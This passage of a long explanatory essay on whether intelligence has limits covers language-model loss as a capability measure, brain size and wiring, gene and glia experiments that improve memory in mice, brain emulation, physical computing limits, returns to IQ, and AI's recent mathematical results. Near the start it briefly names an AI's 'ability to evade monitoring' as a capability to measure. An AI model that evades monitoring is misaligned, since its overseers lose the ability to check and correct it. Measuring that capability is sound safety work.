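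Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls the loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on the loss could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Developers could also manipulate the loss by changing the training data or the format of the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be arbitrarily capable.

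Each company also tests on its own private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Pachocki could be right that prediction is the foundation of a model's abilities even if Kaplan is right that it is a poor measure of them. Reinforcement learning needs a model to start from, and o3 might have been much weaker if it had started from GPT-3.5. But o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, and Ivanov found large gains at a fixed loss. A floor under the loss therefore limits how well a model can guess the next word of someone else's text, but the model can still learn to solve problems without getting any better at guessing.

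Still, none of this evidence rules out a ceiling for a network of fixed size. Companies have spent only three years improving the training of models with similar losses, and they may not have reached the limit yet.

### What carries over to brains

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter measures something different from the 4.7 bits that microscopy suggests for a synapse. Morris and colleagues measured what a network could use in its predictions, while the synapse figure is a theoretical maximum. The closest human equivalent to their measurement is what people remember, which Landauer put at a billion bits. Spread over 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, that is a hundred-thousandth of a bit per synapse. A language model could hold the same amount in 500 million parameters at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. Either the brain is very far from full or it uses its synapses very differently from the way a language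 model uses its parameters.

Brains and language models also differ in how much data they have for their size. The 8-billion-parameter model had almost 1,900 training tokens per parameter. A person who takes in ten bits per second for a century gets about 0.0003 bits per synapse. If the scaling law applied to brains, they would be extremely large networks with very little data, and would gain far more from extra experience than from extra synapses. That would favour the argument in *Limits to Learning*, which adds that most people were illiterate for most of history because they lacked teaching, not because their brains couldn't learn to read. But nobody has fitted a scaling law to brains, and they may learn much more from each observation than transformers do.

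The general lesson about training seems safer to apply to people than any of the numbers. Networks with much the same loss became considerably more capable through practice and longer reasoning, as people do through education and writing things down. It is harder to infer what greater size would do for a person, because every network in the Chinchilla experiments had its full size from the start of training. An adult who received extra neurons would have to fit them into a brain that had learned for decades without them.

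## Enlarging, altering and simulating brains

Nobody has added neurons to a healthy adult to see whether the person could learn more. But evolution has produced brains of very different sizes, and biologists have enlarged and altered the brains of mice. Computer simulation might one day allow much bigger changes.

### What a larger brain costs

A cow's brain is more than a hundred times larger than a mouse's, yet the cow is no cleverer. In *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), the journalist Douglas Fox attributes much of this to wiring. Species with bigger brains usually have bigger neurons that sit further apart. The axons, which carry signals between neurons, have to be longer, so the signals arrive later. A signal takes over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

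Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases its signal speed by only about 40 percent. If a brain became twice as long, wide and tall, its longest axons would have to carry signals twice as fast to keep the delay the same. By these figures, they would need to be four times as wide. Each would then take up 32 times as much space (16 times the cross-section and twice the length) in a brain with only eight times the volume. This calculation overstates the space needed for axons with thick fatty insulation, which gain more speed from extra width.

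Larger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to cancel the delay from longer distances, and their neurons make too few long-distance connections to stay as well linked as in smaller brains. Wiring still takes up a larger share of the space. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that white matter, which is mostly axons, grows as roughly the 1.23 power of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. A brain with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter. In a 2003 review, Simon Laughlin and Sejnowski compared the ways brains save space and energy with the design of electronic networks.

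Smaller neurons would shorten the connections between them, but very thin axons are unreliable. Axons produce electrical pulses with ion channels, protein valves that heat can open by accident. Laughlin and colleagues calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel opening this way can set off a false signal. Scientific American reports that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

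Primate brains need less extra mass to add neurons than most brains do, because their neurons stay small. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles, while in rodents it rises by only 60 percent. Fox gives the human brain 100 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms, and a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted closer to 86 billion in the human brain. She also found about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but nearly all were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex had only about a third as many neurons as a human's.

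In the neuroscientist Michel Hofman's model of the primate brain, processing power peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, between two and three times the modern human average. Nobody can check this, since no primate has had a brain that large. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Fox only that "a law of diminishing returns" very likely applies to adding brain cells. Laughlin also expected diminishing returns and doubted that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light.

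Wiring may also help explain cognitive differences between people. In 2009 one research group found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and another linked fast, direct communication with better working memory in 29 people. These are only correlations, but they suggest that enlarging a brain could bring less benefit if it lengthened the paths.

### Changing how synapses learn

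Biologists can alter the learning rules of existing neurons rather than add new ones. At many synapses, a protein called the NMDA receptor detects when two connected cells are active together and helps strengthen the connection between them, much as in Hebb's rule. Tang, Shimizu and colleagues (1999), in *Genetic Enhancement of Learning and Memory in Mice*, made mice produce extra NR2B, one component of this receptor, in the forebrain. The mice's synapses strengthened more easily, and they did better than ordinary mice in several tests of learning and memory.

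*Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation*, a later study of mice with the same kind of change, describes a test in a T-shaped maze where the mice had to choose the arm they had not visited last time. Altered and unaltered mice were about equally accurate during training, but the altered mice did better when they had to wait between runs.

| Wait | Ordinary mice correct | Altered mice correct |
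|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 55.2% | 75.1% |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 63.5% |

Guessing would be correct on 50 percent of trials. With the correction for guessing that Standing used for pictures, the ordinary mice remembered on about 10 percent of trials after one minute and on none after three. The altered mice remembered on 50 percent after one minute and 27 percent after three. They still forgot quickly, but they remembered more after three minutes than the ordinary mice did after one.

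Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009) extended the result to rats in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*. The review *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* reports that extra NR2B also improved memory in aged animals, and lists several other single-gene changes that improve memory in mice.

The altered mice responded normally to brief pain, but *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain* reports that they reacted more strongly after inflammation. According to *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, the mice were unusually sensitive to touch one and three days after an injection that caused inflammation. The extra receptors were also active in two brain areas that process pain, so the same change that helped the mice remember a maze probably made their pain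 worse.

Making synapses strengthen more easily doesn't always improve memory. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor* compares mice with different versions of the receptor and finds that greater strengthening improved memory only if synapses could still weaken normally. One version increased strengthening but impaired weakening, and those mice had memory deficits. This fits Benna and Fusi's model, in which memory gets drastically worse when strengthening and weakening are out of balance.

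### Adding human cells and a human gene

In 2013 Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues put human glia, brain cells that do not fire electrical pulses, into the forebrains of newborn mice. Most of the cells became astrocytes, a type of glia that surrounds synapses and affects how they work. According to Scientific American's *Human Brain Cells Make Mice Smart*, a human astrocyte has about 20 times the volume of a rodent astrocyte and covers some 2 million synapses, compared with 100,000 in rodents. The transplanted cells kept their human size and shape and connected with the mice's own cells.

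These mice needed much less stimulation to strengthen their synapses. They also learned better in three tests, according to *Clever glia* (Spitzer, Agathou and Karadottir, 2013), a commentary on the experiment. The mice had to associate a place or sound with a shock, find an escape hole on a platform (the Barnes maze), and notice that an object had moved. They did better than both untreated mice and mice with transplanted mouse glia, so surgery and extra cells alone can't explain the difference.

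The human cells released more of a signalling protein called TNF-alpha, and drugs that counteracted the protein erased the advantage. The cells' size may therefore not explain the advantage either. A chemical might produce much of the benefit without any human cells, although the researchers suspected that several mechanisms were involved.

The nearest thing to a test of a bigger brain comes from ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans. It makes neuron-producing cells multiply before birth. In 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues studied adult mice with this gene. According to Mouse Genome Informatics, a genetics database, the embryos had about 50 percent more dividing cells of one neuron-producing type, and the adults had a larger neocortex (the brain's outer layer) with more neurons. The neurons' branches and synaptic spines were unchanged.

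*Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, from MPI-CBG, the institute where Xing worked, describes a cage where water was available in only one corner, and the corner changed every day. Mice with the gene made fewer mistakes in finding the water. They were also less anxious and spent longer in the brightly lit centre of an open arena.

"Smarter" may be too broad a word for this. The database reports normal performance in the Barnes maze and in learning to associate a place with a shock, two of the abilities that the human glia improved. Lower anxiety might also have helped the mice explore the corners, though nobody seems to have separated the two effects. *Human SERPINA3 induces neocortical folding and improves cognitive ability in mice* finds that SERPINA3, like ARHGAP11B, enlarges the mouse neocortex.

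Altering a brain's architecture can improve performance, but none of these studies measured the limit on what a mouse can learn. The altered mice learned faster, remembered longer or made fewer mistakes on tasks that ordinary mice can also learn. To show that the limit had risen, researchers would need a task that ordinary mice can't master even with a lifetime of training. All the extra cells were present by birth or just after, so these experiments don't show that an adult brain could make use of new ones.

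### Whether evolution has already taken the cheap gains

If one gene can improve a mouse's memory, it is surprising that ordinary mice don't already have a version that does so. Perhaps evolution has found every easy improvement, and any that remain have hidden drawbacks. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg took this challenge seriously and suggested checking each proposed enhancement for a reason evolution might have missed it.

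Some improvements to the brain had drawbacks that were too serious in the past but are manageable now. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so doubling its energy use would take roughly 400 extra kilocalories a day. Needing that much more food could be fatal in a famine, but the food costs very little in a rich country. Similarly, a caesarean section can deliver a baby whose head is too big for the birth canal.

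Evolution also selects for reproduction, not for what people want for themselves. A gift for abstract mathematics might not have helped a hunter-gatherer have more surviving children. Even a change that evolution would favour may never evolve, because the necessary mutations may not occur or every intermediate step may be worse. ARHGAP11B could be an example, because ordinary mice lack the gene. Fox quotes the biologist Heinrich Reichert, who compares evolution's problem to building a battleship out of modified airplane parts.

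The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth argues in Scientific American that the underlying design of brains may already be close to the best possible. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but Roth says their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages evolve the same solution, there is often little left to improve. But this is evidence about the best way to arrange neurons, and a computer could use something else.

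The evolutionary argument seems strongest against the idea that a small change could make people cleverer without drawbacks. The NR2B mice are evidence for this, since their better memory came with worse pain. The argument is much weaker against changes whose drawbacks people can accept or treat. It also leaves room for gains within the human range. People differ considerably in intelligence, so the average brain can't be the best the human design allows.

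### What a simulated brain inherits

A brain emulation would avoid many of the biological drawbacks. Bostrom and Sandberg's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes how one might be built by scanning a brain in fine detail, working out from the scan how its parts behave, and running the result on a computer. A successful emulation would be a "1-to-1 model" that includes all the brain's relevant properties.

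A faithful emulation would keep most of the original's limits. If the person could relate only four variables at once, the emulation would have the same limit. It would also have the same number of synapses for storing memories, the same learning rules, and the same habits. This is why Chalmers argued that greater fidelity stops adding intelligence past a certain point.

Running an emulation faster helps with problems that only need more time, but it might never produce an idea that the emulated brain couldn't form, as in Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed. A faster emulation would also reach Hanson's retirement age sooner in calendar time.

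Copying probably adds more. In a 2012 paper on the advantages of digital minds, Kaj Sotala points out that they could copy themselves onto any available hardware. Training a surgeon takes decades, but a copy of an emulated surgeon would need no training. A saved copy could also replace one that had become rigid. A thousand copies could each study a different subject and together know far more than one brain can hold. But each would have the same storage capacity as the original, and unless somebody learned how to merge their memories, they would have to explain things to each other in words.

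Raising the limit on a single emulation's abilities would require editing it. Some drawbacks of a larger brain would then disappear. The program sets the delay along a simulated axon, so new neurons need not slow the others down, and an ion channel misfires only if the program makes it. Side effects might also be easier to avoid. For example, an editor could add NR2B receptors in the hippocampus without adding them in the areas that process pain.

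Adding large numbers of neurons is harder, because somebody has to decide how they connect to the existing ones. Growing an enlarged emulation from infancy might solve this, since the ARHGAP11B mice wired in their extra neurons as they developed. But that would require simulating how a brain grows, which a scan of an adult brain doesn't record.

### How close brain emulation is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 when neighbouring fields are included.

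*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) says that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate models of neural activity, some cells other than neurons, the effects of hormones, and the changes that learning makes to the wiring. No existing model has all of these. A group at the University of California, Berkeley built a model from the exact wiring of a fruit fly's 140,000 neurons, and its activity during feeding and grooming matched that of real flies reasonably well. However, most of the simulated brain was switched off, and it could not learn. An emulation that cannot learn could never know more than the original brain did when it was scanned.

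The largest attempt came from Fudan University in China, where researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI models). They guessed the wiring from a brain scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model simulated five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed, which would have taken ten hours. Most of the delay came from sending messages between processors, a problem similar to the wiring problem in large brains.

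The cost of mapping a brain's wiring is falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to check the traced neurons. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough. Chemists can swell brain tissue to 20 times its size so that ordinary microscopes can trace its connections, and a Google program has cut the checking by a factor of about 80.

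Recording neural activity is further behind. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal, and the best attempt covers half of the roughly 300 neurons in a tiny worm for a few minutes. Optical methods can record a million cells 20 times a second. Recording all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second, as Schons would like, would produce 860,000 times as much data.

Schons gives these estimates for a first convincing emulation, and calls the dates for mice and humans optimistic:

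| Brain | Neurons | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or young fish | under 1 million | about $100 million | 3 to 8 years away |
| Mouse | 70 million | about $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | 86 billion | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s |

The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the work could take another ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, so the last row depends on further savings. AI could speed up the analysis, but Schons doubts it can do much to speed up the chemistry of preparing tissue.

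Running an emulation would be expensive too, since a human brain with even the simplest neurons would need around 20,000 GPUs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improvements have increased computing per dollar about 1.5-fold each year. After 17 years at that rate, the computing power of those 20,000 GPUs would cost what 20 GPUs cost now.

Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would probably be a generic mind without anyone's memories. It might still be intelligent, but the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks in *Everything and More* whether a wiring diagram would be enough to produce even a generic intelligence. If brain chemistry also matters, the task becomes much harder to define. He contrasts these doubts with Sandberg's 2014 estimate of a 50 percent chance of emulation by 2064.

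### Improving a mind that nobody understands

How much an emulation could improve depends partly on how well its makers understand it. Sandberg, quoted in *Everything and More*, wrote that emulation requires "just understanding of the component parts and their functional interactions". In principle, someone could copy a brain neuron by neuron without knowing how it thinks. Hanson expects early emulations to be made this way, so their owners would find only modest improvements by tweaking them.

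Critics doubt that copying without understanding would work, because neurons do things that nobody would think to measure. For example, a rat that gets sick several hours after trying a new food will then avoid that food. In 2015 Chinnakkaruppan Adaikkan and Kobi Rosenblum described chemical changes in the taste area of the cortex that last for hours and could link the taste to the later sickness. If a team assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds, its emulation would fail to learn the aversion, and the team might not know where to look for the fault. If developers have to understand what each circuit does to get an emulation working, they will already know a lot about how to enlarge it.

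Mandelbaum's question about chemistry also applies here. The parts of a brain that matter most for learning may be the hardest to reproduce accurately from a scan, because learning happens over days and a scan captures only one moment.

Even if they didn't understand how an emulation worked, its owners could try thousands of changes on thousands of copies and keep whatever helped. The receptor experiments suggest that this could work but would be risky. Tang's team improved memory in mice without a full theory of how mice think, but a different version of the same receptor made memory worse. Some harms would take subjective years to appear, and if emulations can suffer, many of the failed copies would.

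The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Schons values emulations mainly as research tools, because scientists could alter any neuron and watch the effect, which they can't do in a living person. Such experiments might soon help them understand a mind that nobody understood at first. The first improvements still seem likely to be small changes to speed, memory or motivation, with large changes to the architecture coming later. No experiment has yet shown how much either kind of change could improve a mind.

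### Physical limits on any hardware

Even a completely redesigned mind on better hardware could not send signals faster than light, which limits how fast a mind of a given size can think. At about 10 metres per second, a signal travelling along axons crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 15 milliseconds. Light crosses a 100-metre data centre in about a third of a microsecond. If every brain-wide signal had to cross the building, an emulation there could run at most about 45,000 times faster than a person. Vinge's mind that runs a million times faster would have to fit within about 4.5 metres.

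Energy sets another limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist who measured human memory) showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. On 20 watts, a brain could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second.

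If each of its 10<sup>14</sup> synapses receives one signal a second, the brain uses about 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per signal, nearly 70 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. The comparison is rough, because a signal may involve more than one bit and the brain also uses energy to keep its cells alive. Still, the gap leaves a lot of room for more efficient hardware. Current chips are much less efficient than the brain. At about 700 watts each, 20,000 GPUs would use 14 megawatts, as much as 700,000 brains. In principle, a computer could even avoid most of the energy use Landauer described, since the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computation can run without erasing its intermediate steps.

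The remaining bounds are far more remote. The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits in a region of a given size and energy. For an object of mass m kilograms that fits in a sphere with a radius of R metres, it is

maximum bits = 2.6 × 10<sup>43</sup> × m × R

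A 1.4-kilogram brain, treated as a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres, could hold at most about 2.5 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits, or about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> times the 4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits that its synapses might store.

No working computer could get near that figure. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a more realistic maximum of about 10<sup>31</sup> bits for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. A mind that started with a brain's storage and doubled it every year without getting larger or heavier would reach Lloyd's limit in about 55 years and Bekenstein's in about 92. Both limits rule out unbounded intelligence for a mind of fixed size, but they are so high that they hardly constrain the practical form of the claim. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite natural systems usually slows long before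 such extremes.

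## What greater intelligence achieves in practice

A mind far below the physical limits might still gain little from becoming more intelligent, if the extra ability has no practical use. Researchers can check whether more able people achieve more, and whether the advantage shrinks towards the top. But this evidence covers only the human range, so evidence about greater ability has to come from particular tasks that machines now do better than people.

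### Whether ability stops paying among people

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the common belief that intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120. The average IQ is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The paper used data on 48,558 people from four long-running American and British studies, the oldest of which began in 1957. These studies measured people's ability in youth and later recorded how they did in work, education, health and social life.

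Brown and colleagues found no threshold above which more ability stopped helping. Ability explained between 0.2 and 26 percent of the differences between people, depending on the kind of outcome. If its benefits ran out, a curve that flattens or turns down would fit these records better than a straight line, but allowing for a curve explained only about another 0.1 percent.

However, a representative sample contains few extremely able people. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, so a sample this size would include around 65 of them, and only one or two people above 160. Such people also get nearly every question right on ordinary tests, which makes it hard to measure differences between them.

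The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, avoided both problems. It gave children under 13 the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for people about four years older, so that even very able children would get some questions wrong. In 2010 Kimberley Robertson, Stijn Smeets, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow used its results to argue that ability still matters within the top 1 percent. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) repeat the argument with more than 2,300 participants. They divided the participants into four groups by score and followed them for 25 years. All were in the top 1 percent at age 13, yet those in the highest group were more likely than those in the lowest to earn doctorates, publish research and obtain patents.

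Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) had earlier followed up the study's most able group, roughly the top one in 10,000, after ten years. Over half of its members pursued doctorates, more than 50 times the usual rate of about 1 percent, so an even more able group could at most double that share. Many of these children also received special teaching, and their families had entered them for the test, so ability may not fully explain the result.

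### What top earners reveal

The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Better-paid men generally had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed level at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of around 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

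The University of Amsterdam (2023), where some of the work was done, notes that the data cover only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' explanation that family resources or luck are more likely than ability to produce extreme success.

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites the plateau as evidence of decreasing returns to intelligence. That doesn't follow, because Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people at each wage, not the average wage of people at each level of ability. In a hypothetical country, every IQ point adds €500 to a man's salary, and one man in a hundred, picked at random, also inherits a company that pays him a million euros a year. The top 1 percent of earners would then have average ability, and the men just below them would be the most intelligent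 in the country, even though every extra IQ point added the same amount.

Kording and Marinescu also mention the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed a group of children with IQs above 140 and concluded that "intellect and achievement are far from perfectly correlated". Terman's study rejected two future Nobel prize winners because their scores were too low. This is weak evidence, because if one ordinary child in a million wins a Nobel prize, and a high IQ multiplies the chance by 100, a group of 1,500 children would be expected to produce only 0.15 winners.

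### From the cleverest people to greater minds

Even a perfectly linear relationship between IQ and achievement among humans wouldn't establish what happens beyond the human range. An IQ is a person's rank in the population converted to a score. The highest-ranking of 8 billion people would score about 195, so the scale has no clear meaning for a mind far more intelligent than any human.

Czerwinski (2025) raises a problem that applies even within the human range. If a questionnaire about mental health, for example, doesn't measure the same thing in people of different intelligence, it can distort the apparent relationship between intelligence and mental health. A curved relationship could look linear, or a linear one could look curved.

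Many of the rewards in these studies also depend on doing better than other people. A lawyer who becomes more intelligent may win more cases, but if all lawyers improve equally, they will win no more cases in total. A new vaccine, however, benefits people whether or not its inventor is more intelligent than anyone else. Income includes both kinds of reward, so it is a poor guide to what a society would gain from greater intelligence.

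### Games with and without room for improvement

In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw. A child can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon, and a superintelligence could not beat that child, though it might set better traps for a careless opponent.

The best human Go players were evidently far from the limit of skill at the game, though they couldn't have learned how far by playing one another. People had played Go for more than two thousand years when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The following year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

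The best chess programs no longer have human rivals, and they now seem less and less able to beat each other. They draw so often from the normal starting position that testers usually start games from lopsided positions instead. In chess, greater intelligence can therefore be decisive against a weaker player even though it adds almost nothing against another strong one.

### Forecasting a chaotic system

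In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast becomes useless once they reach a certain size. If better instruments make the initial error r times smaller, the forecast lasts longer by

extra days = 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(r)

A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, so it adds about 20 days.

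| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1 million times | 40 |
| 10<sup>55</sup> times | 365 |

The gain is logarithmic, so it has no ceiling in this simple model. In the real atmosphere, each further improvement probably extends the forecast by less than the table shows, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit forecasts to a few weeks, however good the measurements.

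Intelligence could still help improve the forecasting model or find better places for instruments. A limit on prediction also doesn't always keep people from getting what they want, because intelligence could make the forecast less important, for example by helping them design houses that survive any storm.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the economic idea of marginal returns to think about the limits on what intelligence can achieve. A marginal return is the gain from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

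He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose constraints, including laws, safety rules and their own reluctance to change.
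- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, can't be broken.

Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time. Researchers could build a larger particle accelerator, or develop a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals. Only the physical laws are absolute. The limits therefore explain why a much more intelligent mind might not transform everything within days, but they don't imply that the returns to intelligence stay low for decades.

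Kording and Marinescu turn a similar idea into an equation. They divide the economy into physical work, P, and intelligence work, I, which includes anything people can do remotely. Total output is

Y = (τP<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − τ)I<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where τ is the weight on physical work and ρ describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, like a cook and a recipe, and output needs both. If ρ is between 0 and 1, more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

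The difference is enormous. Here is an example with equal weights and a fixed amount of physical work, P = 1:

| Intelligence work | Output when ρ = −1 | Output when ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

In the middle column, infinite intelligence could only double output. In the last column, there is no limit.

Kording and Marinescu think the economy is more like the middle column. For their main simulations they take ρ from studies of how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing, but those studies may be a poor guide to how easily thinking replaces physical work. The ceiling also depends on the amount of physical work staying fixed. If intelligent machines can design and run factories that build more robots, P grows too and the ceiling rises. Kording and Marinescu treat physical capital as nearly fixed because it has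 grown much more slowly than AI. The price of industrial robots, for example, took 30 years to fall to about a fifth of what it was.

Those who argue that the returns to intelligence are already shrinking cite a Danish study in which workers who used chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time. The study is a fair measure of what early chatbots did for office workers, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that can finish a day's work on their own.

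### Whether people are already close to the best

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think that, apart from games like chess, there are relatively few real tasks where human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform people. They expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid because the outcome is partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

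A perfect forecaster can score barely better than a fairly good one. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and gets an average penalty of 0.21, while someone who says 60 percent gets 0.22. The scores are close because almost all of the penalty is unavoidable.

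But how much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with better information about how people intend to vote might be 95 percent certain of the same election's outcome. A more intelligent forecaster can't enlarge a poll that has already been taken, but might find other useful data or infer more from the data everyone has.

In Asia Times, the economist Noah Smith quotes François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, as comparing greater intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. A ball that is already almost round can't get much rounder. Chollet accepts that individual people are not quite at the limit and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but he thinks people can get much of the benefit of those through tools. Smith had earlier suggested something similar, observing that the mathematician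 Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but sounds like any fairly smart person when he discusses where to have lunch.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the blogger oliviahelens, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. It also draws a parallel with the history of chess, which seems apt because grandmasters, like Go players, were badly placed to judge how close they were to the best possible play.

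Smith doesn't know whether Chollet is right, but thinks AI could bring huge gains in productivity either way. A society can build more computers much faster than it can raise more people. AI could also learn from factory sensors the many small tricks that no single worker could explain. His example is the glass company Zeiss, where nobody knows everything that goes into making its mirrors, which are so smooth that one the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre. AI might also find patterns too complicated for people to grasp but regular enough to exploit. Finding such patterns could itself count as greater intelligence, so whether Smith and Chollet disagree depends partly on how intelligence is defined.

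### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of these ideas because it has many problems that the best people in the world tried and failed to solve. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described AI's greatest mathematical successes as solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician known for his puzzles. Within four months, AI had solved far more famous problems.

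*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a single release by OpenAI that October, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. It reported that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. One paper made the first large advance on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain values closely connected to the spacing of the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians knew that these values lay within a strip around that line, but had excluded only a thin sliver at its edges. OpenAI's model excluded a quarter of the strip. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the whole hypothesis.

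djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

Human mathematicians were evidently nowhere near the limit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are already almost as good at reasoning as anything could be. Chollet could answer that the machines won through speed and memory rather than intelligence. Better memory may have been important. The paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together, and a system that has read nearly all of mathematics is well placed to notice such combinations. Speed seems less likely to explain most of the results. Leech and colleagues report that each result used about three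 hours of ordinary computing on average, which rules out the use of 10,000 AI agents for most of them. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for those.

The results also suggest that returns can rise before they fall. Five years earlier, AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems. For most of the time since, they improved without solving any famous problems, and then they solved dozens in a few months. One likely reason is that people had already solved the easier problems and left many that were slightly too hard for them. A system that surpasses the best human mathematicians can quickly solve a large share of those.

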